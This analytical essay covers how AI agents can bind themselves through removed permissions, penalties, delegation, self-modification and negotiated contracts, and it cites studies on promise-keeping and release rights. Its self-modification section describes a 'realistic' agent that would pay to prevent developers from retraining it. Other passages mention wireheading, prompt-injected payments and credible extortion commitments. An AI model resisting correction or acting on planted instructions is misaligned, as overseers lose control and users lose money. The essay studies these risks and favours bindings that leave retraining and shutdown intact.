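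Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) report error rates of this sort in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* They had six language models act as assistants in a simulated company chat. A team member asked the assistant to do something once a condition held, such as booking a room once an agenda was final, and the assistant promised to do it. When nobody cancelled the request, Llama-3.1-8B failed to keep the promise in 64% of runs, and Qwen3.5-9B failed in 8%. Some of these failures came from one type of request, which left out the text the assistant was supposed to post. Llama was also much more likely to drop a promise when the condition was met after twenty other steps than after one, though two other models showed the opposite pattern. A developer therefore can't assume that agents in general drift, and needs figures for the particular model.

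The forecast has to be fairly precise because constraints have drawbacks. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a page will trick the assistant into sending away 5,000 during its task, which is an expected loss of 50. There is also a 20% chance that the task will require a genuine payment, and failing to make it would cost 100, so giving up permission to make payments has an expected cost of 20. The assistant should give it up. If the chance of being tricked were 0.3%, the expected loss would be 15, and the assistant should keep the permission.

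The forecast must also describe what the agent will actually do. An assistant might reason that because it would ignore malicious instructions now, it will also ignore them later. It would then see no benefit in the constraint, just as a naive hyperbolic discounter sees no benefit in a lock.

### Removing options

Removing a permission does not constrain the assistant if it can restore the permission with one command, because planted instructions could cause it to do so. Someone or something else has to control whether the permission is restored, such as the user or a separate program.

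The agent can't simply assign this job. Tang and colleagues point out that an agent cannot directly commit another agent, so "A colleague will call you back" is an empty promise unless the agent can delegate the call. Similarly, a key holder must have accepted the role and be able to perform it. The key holder's interests also matter. *Conditional Recall* (2025) cites work showing that many standard auction designs are unworkable when auctioneers can profit from what they learn, unless something commits the auctioneers as well. A payment company that earns a fee on each transfer would have a similar conflict of interest if it held the assistant's key.

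Chan and colleagues propose a less drastic arrangement called an *oversight layer*, which monitors an agent's actions and lets somebody step in, for example by rejecting a payment. Suppose the user must approve every payment, and the delay from each approval causes a loss of 5. With a 20% chance of a genuine payment, the average loss from delay is 1. If one fraudulent request in ten gets past the user, fraud adds another 5. The total loss of about 6 is much smaller than the 20 that the assistant loses by giving up payments altogether. But Chan and colleagues say that people may ignore warnings that are too frequent or complicated. A user who approved everything would lose about 51, slightly more than with no constraint.

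AI agents may also be able to remove some options that people cannot. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of a system committed to erasing any private information that others reveal to it. People can't reliably forget things at will, so they may leak the information later.

Removing one option leaves the others in place, so the forecast has to cover what the agent would do instead. Without permission to pay, for example, the manipulated assistant could still tell the user that a fraudulent bill was genuine.

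### Changing values

Whether a penalty or deposit works depends partly on the chance of detection. Let g be what the agent gains by breaking its commitment, p the probability that someone detects the breach, and F the penalty for a detected breach. Breaking the commitment is worth g − pF more than keeping it, so the penalty deters a value-maximising agent only if

pF > g.

If breaking a commitment gains the agent 40 and the probability of detection is 0.25, the penalty must exceed 160 to deter it. A penalty of 100 would reduce the agent's expected reward by only 25, so it would still gain 15 on average by breaking the commitment. The same condition applies to a deposit that the agent forfeits if caught.

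Several practical difficulties raise the required amount:

- **Mistaken penalties.** If inspectors wrongly penalise a compliant agent with probability q, the condition becomes (p − q)F > g. With q at 0.05, F must exceed 200, and at that level even an agent that keeps its commitment loses 10 on average.
- **Delay.** An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 that pays ten steps after the breach counts the penalty at only 35% of its size, so F must exceed about 459. A hyperbolic discounter with k at 1 would divide it by 11, so F must exceed 1,760.
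- **Inability to pay.** An agent that has only 100 to lose cannot pay 160. The probability of detection would have to rise above 0.4.

Even a large enough penalty works only if it enters the values that select the action. If a habitual system controls the choice and learned its values without the penalty, the penalty has no effect, even if a deliberative system represents it. A language model may state the penalty correctly without this affecting what it does. Chan and colleagues note that many human commitment devices rely on social norms or threats of action in the physical world. Designers can describe these to a language model, but it isn't clear how reliably the model will respond. They could test this by varying the penalty F and checking whether the model breaks its commitments less often once pF exceeds g.

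AI agents are not legal entities, so a court would have to fine the user or the company behind the agent. Chan and colleagues suggest *identity binding*, which links an agent's actions to a person or company that others can hold to account. But a fine on the user changes the user's incentives, and it affects the agent only if the user then instructs it differently or the agent already gives weight to its user's losses. Sajja and Zimmermann conclude from their contract experiments that an economy of agents will need real institutional incentives, because otherwise people and their agents may both favour breaking contracts for profit.

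### Changing the selection rule

An agent can also change how it chooses by adopting a fixed plan, delegating the decision to another program or rewriting itself. A fixed plan is weak in the same way as any resolution with nothing to enforce it, because the agent may compare its options again.

Delegation avoids this by taking the decision away from the agent. For example, a customer's agent could give a short program control of the final payment for a food delivery, and the program would release the money when the food arrives. A *smart contract* does this on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party can rewrite. The supplier can read the contract before starting work. Chan and colleagues think such software is the most promising commitment device in the short term, but it can enforce only terms it can check. If an agreement depends on a building's appearance, for instance, the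 program may have no reliable digital source for that information.

Agents could go further and let each other read the programs that choose their actions. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called the resulting stable outcomes *program equilibria* in 2004. *Conditional Recall* lists the ways this can fail: the agents may be unable to inspect the code fully, or somebody may change it afterwards. A language model is especially difficult to inspect because its behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights that nobody can read like ordinary code. A short program that controls the money is therefore easier to inspect than the agent that would otherwise control it.

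Neither method necessarily binds the agent's user. Chan and colleagues observe that if a commitment depends on altering the agent's weights so that it will take some action, the user can still shut the agent down.

### Agents that can rewrite themselves

Self-modification seems to be the most thorough way for an agent to bind itself, since an agent that could rewrite its own program could make itself keep any plan. Whether it would use this power well depends on how it evaluates the future. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan et al., 2016) compares three ways an agent might do this.

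In their model, the agent chooses an ordinary action at each step and also chooses the policy or *utility function* it will use at the next step. A utility function scores how well things are going, here from 0 to 1. Reward is a special case, in which the score is simply the last reward the agent received. The three kinds of agent evaluate their options as follows:

- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that time.
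- An *ignorant* agent uses its present utility function, but assumes that it will keep following its present policy even if it modifies itself.
- A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but correctly predicts how its modified self will choose.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess through a text interface and discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent earns an average of 0.6 per step while it tries to win. If it replaced the function, it would stop trying to win, and its later play would earn only 0.1 per step by the original function.

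| Agent | Value of keeping the function | Value of replacing it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Replace |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | Keep |

The hedonistic agent expects that replacing its utility function will give it a perfect score of 1 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, this is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and Everitt and colleagues prove that nothing can be worth more to such an agent. The ignorant agent thinks the replacement won't change its play, so it is indifferent and might damage itself by accident. The realistic agent values the replacement at 0.6 for the current step and 0.1 for every later one, a discounted total of 1.5, so it leaves its utility function alone.

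Their main theorem shows that if the realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later switches to will choose actions that are equally good by its *original* utility function. In the proof, an optimal agent won't adopt a policy that would choose badly after some observation, because those bad choices lower the value of adopting it. Any policy it does adopt is therefore also optimal, and the same reasoning applies at the next step. The agent may still make harmless changes, such as switching to a faster program that behaves the same way. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown that an agent judging by its present utility won't change its utility function or its discounting, but it assumed that the agent modifies itself only when this brings a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues' theorem holds however the agent breaks ties.

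The ignorant agent resembles the naive discounter, and the realistic agent resembles the sophisticated one. Of the three agents, only the realistic one could recognise a reason to bind itself. The hedonistic agent doesn't mind if its goals change, because it expects to be satisfied by whatever goals it then has, and the ignorant agent doesn't foresee how the change will affect its actions.

The theorem assumes exponential discounting. A hyperbolic discounter with the same foresight would prefer to rewrite itself. Six days before it must choose between 100 and 150, it would give up as much for a change to its later discounting that makes it wait for the 150 as it would for a lock. The theorem also doesn't rule out wireheading. The chess agent would not alter its utility function, but it might still tamper with the chess program to make the program report wins.

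### Whether the agent would resist correction

The realistic agent is attractive for self-binding because it can preserve its goals, but this also makes it harder to correct. Suppose the designers realise that they gave it the wrong utility function and decide to retrain it. By its present utility function, the outcome is worth 2 if they retrain it and 6 if they leave it alone. It would give up as much as 4 to prevent the retraining, for the same reason that it would give up some utility to protect itself against an attacker.

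Everitt and colleagues list this among the problems with realistic agents. Their model leaves out changes that other people make to the agent, so the resistance follows from how the agent evaluates its future and is not part of the theorem. They mention two related problems:

- An agent that is still learning what people want may modify itself so that it stops learning, because it judges the future by the utility function it has now.
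- An agent may stop exploring, because trying uncertain actions lowers its expected utility. It might then never discover that its picture of the world is wrong.

A self-binding agent would have reason to guard its bindings against human correction, at least where the correction would change its goals. A developer's correction can look as harmful as a malicious instruction when the agent judges both by its present values. Unlike an attacker, the developer has the right to make the change, but the agent recognises that right only if its values or rules include it.

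Restricting the bindings an agent can create is safer than giving it a utility function that penalises every self-modification. Everitt and colleagues consider such a penalty unnecessary for realistic agents and point out that it would also discourage useful changes, such as a faster program. The penalty wouldn't make the agent accept correction either. Developers could let an assistant give up its permission to make payments, since this doesn't make it any harder to retrain or switch off. They could prevent it from copying itself to a server outside their control or giving its only key to a program they cannot stop, since either ability would make it much harder to correct.

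### Contracts that agents negotiate

Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, tested whether language models do better when they can bind themselves. Two copies of a model play on a four-by-four board of mostly red and blue squares. To enter a square, a player must pay a chip of the same colour. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue, and each also has two green chips for the corner squares. A player who crosses the board scores 20 points plus 5 for every chip left over, and a player who doesn't scores nothing. The shortest route takes six moves, so each player can score at most 20 + 10 × 5 = 70 if both finish in six moves and pay six chips each.

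The players can promise to pay for each other's moves, but nothing enforces these promises. Without contracts, the six models broke 32% of their promises on average, from 1% for Haiku-4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. They may have broken some because they lacked the chips to pay.

The researchers then let the players negotiate one of three kinds of contract before the game:

- In a *programmatic trading* contract, the players agree which squares they will pay for. Another model turns the agreement into structured data that both must accept, and the game then transfers the chips automatically.
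- In a *natural-language trading* contract, the players make the same kind of agreement, but a judging model rereads their conversation at every turn to decide whether it covers the move.
- In a *programmatic points* contract, a player promises up to 20 of its points to the other if it finishes, and the game transfers them at the end.

The programmatic trading contract combines two of the designs above. It removes an option, because the player who owes a chip can't refuse to hand it over. It also sets a penalty that is certain to apply. The player could still spend the chip beforehand, but a player who can't hand over a chip when it is due immediately has their whole score reduced to 0.

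With this contract, the players' combined score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where each player needed the other's chips, both finished in 79% of games with this contract, 61% without a contract and 46% with the natural-language contract. The two trading contracts each covered about 2.6 squares per game, but the players needed four chips from each other to finish, so they had to arrange the remaining trades during play. Players with the natural-language contract did so less often. When they declined a trade, they cited the contract as the reason 94% of the time, compared with 74% under the programmatic version. An incomplete contract can therefore do harm if the agents treat it as complete.

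On boards where only one player needed help, programmatic trading raised the weaker player's average score by 68% but made no significant difference to the stronger player's, so the stronger player had little reason to sign. The points contract could have solved this problem by letting the weaker player offer points in exchange for help. But on 39% of these boards, only one player was due any points from the other.

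These results support external enforcement more than strict self-binding. The researchers built the enforcement, and the models only had to negotiate terms and accept them, which they did 86% of the time. No model had to forecast its own future failures. Each model also played only against itself, in a single game with no chance to build a reputation.

### Who may release an agent

A self-binding design must specify who can lift a binding, because one that nobody can lift is dangerous and one that anybody can lift is useless. For promises, Wei and colleagues propose that the agent can be released by the person it made the promise to (the *creditor*), by anyone the creditor names, or by anyone the operator's policy authorises. They call this right to release the agent *standing*. It doesn't depend on rank, so if an assistant has promised Alice that it will book a room, Alice's manager cannot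 cancel the booking unless Alice or the policy authorises it.

In the simulated chats, a colleague, a manager, a bot or Alice herself might cancel the request before the condition held. A model could mistakenly drop a promise on the word of someone with no right to cancel it, or carry it out after the creditor had released the model from it. Without an explicit policy on cancellations, the larger models tended to make the first mistake. Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise after 89% of direct cancellations by a colleague, and gpt-6.1-sol after 83%. Smaller models tended to make the second. Qwen3.5-9B carried out the promise in 69% of runs where the creditor had directly cancelled it, often after acknowledging the cancellation a few messages earlier.

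The two mistakes need different remedies. A one-paragraph policy on who may cancel a promise largely stopped the larger models from obeying the wrong people. It did little for the smaller models, whose mistake was losing track of whether the promise still stood. Adding a reminder of whom the promise was owed to made this second mistake worse in three of the four models that made it, because the reminder still listed an open commitment to Alice after she had cancelled it.

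Wei and colleagues then gave five of the models a ledger in which to record each promise and any change to it. With it, four of them almost never acted on cancelled promises. For Gemma-4-12B, the rate fell from 53% to 4%. But without the policy, the models recorded cancellations as valid when they came from people with no standing to cancel, in 42% to 85% of runs. With both the ledger and the policy, gpt-6-luna handled 83% of cases correctly, compared with 49% with the policy alone. The other four models improved by smaller amounts that could be due to chance.

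A self-binding agent needs a somewhat different rule, because it has no separate creditor. If it counted as its own creditor, it could release itself whenever it was tempted or manipulated. So somebody else must have the right to release it, or the agent must fix the conditions for release in advance. For example, the assistant could regain permission to make payments when it has closed all the unfamiliar pages, or when the user approves a particular payment.

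The release procedure is also a target for manipulation. In one of Wei and colleagues' tests, Alice cancelled her request and a colleague then told the assistant to go ahead after all. Without a policy, five of the six models acted on the colleague's word in 67% to 100% of runs, while gpt-6.1-sol did so in 8%. An attacker might exploit the same weakness by claiming that the user has restored a permission. The experiment included only legitimate team members, so it doesn't show how often such an attack would work. For a binding with serious consequences, it would be safer for a program outside the model to check who is asking for release.

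### The case against binding

The facts may change after an agent has bound itself. An assistant that has given up its permission to make payments can't pay an urgent bill that arrives an hour later. Wyse and colleagues acknowledge that precise contracts may work less well when the parties can't foresee every outcome. The agent may also have been mistaken from the start. For example, it may misunderstand its user and commit money to a project the user doesn't support.

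*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes an extreme case of self-binding. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to guarantee a nuclear launch even if an attack incapacitated its leaders. This made the threat of retaliation more credible, but left little chance to stop the system if it went off by mistake.

The usual proposal is to keep a person in the loop and let the parties renegotiate. This helps, but a commitment meant to influence others may be credible only to the extent that nobody can intervene. A rule for release therefore weakens a threat more than a precaution like giving up payments, where nobody else needs to believe the commitment. The right to intervene isn't always enough either. In 2003 an automated American missile defence system shot down a British aircraft, killing both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system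 but trusted it.

The ability to make credible commitments can also help an agent harm others. Suppose a criminal encrypts data worth 100 to its owner and demands 30 to restore it. If the owner thinks there is a 20% chance that the criminal will restore the data after payment, paying is worth 20 − 30 = −10, and she refuses. If the criminal's agent can prove that it will restore the data, paying is worth 100 − 30 = 70, and the extortion works. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* also warns of a *commitment race*, in which each side hurries to bind itself before the other does. If the two sides make incompatible threats, neither can back down.

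Commitments that help agents cooperate can still harm outsiders. Chan and colleagues note that agents that cooperate better with each other may disadvantage people who are less able to use the technology.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* recommends limiting what kinds of commitments agents may make and where, and points to existing efforts to keep AI out of the nuclear chain of command. It also suggests giving agents unique identifiers so that they can build reputations, which would create trust without irrevocable commitments. But *Conditional Recall* notes that reputation requires accurate monitoring and patient participants, and Wyse and colleagues point out that an agent may have no stable reputation to lose if its owner can create or delete it at will.

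A more basic objection is that designers could set the limits themselves. If an assistant shouldn't be able to make payments while it reads unfamiliar pages, its designer can write that rule. The agent then doesn't need to predict its own failures or have a motive to bind itself, and the designer avoids giving it a power it might use to resist correction. This objection seems right when the danger is known in advance.

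The case for having the designer choose the bindings is weaker where only the agent has the necessary information. Wyse and colleagues could design an enforcement system, but the players had to work out which squares to pay for on each board. Similarly, an assistant may be the first to learn that a task will take it to a suspicious website. The designer could then provide a list of permitted bindings, such as giving up a permission for an hour or placing a deposit below a fixed limit, and let the agent decide when to use them. Each binding would expire automatically, and none would stop the developers from retraining the agent or shutting it down. Such bindings would be of little use to an agent that wants to make credible threats or protect its goals from its developers.
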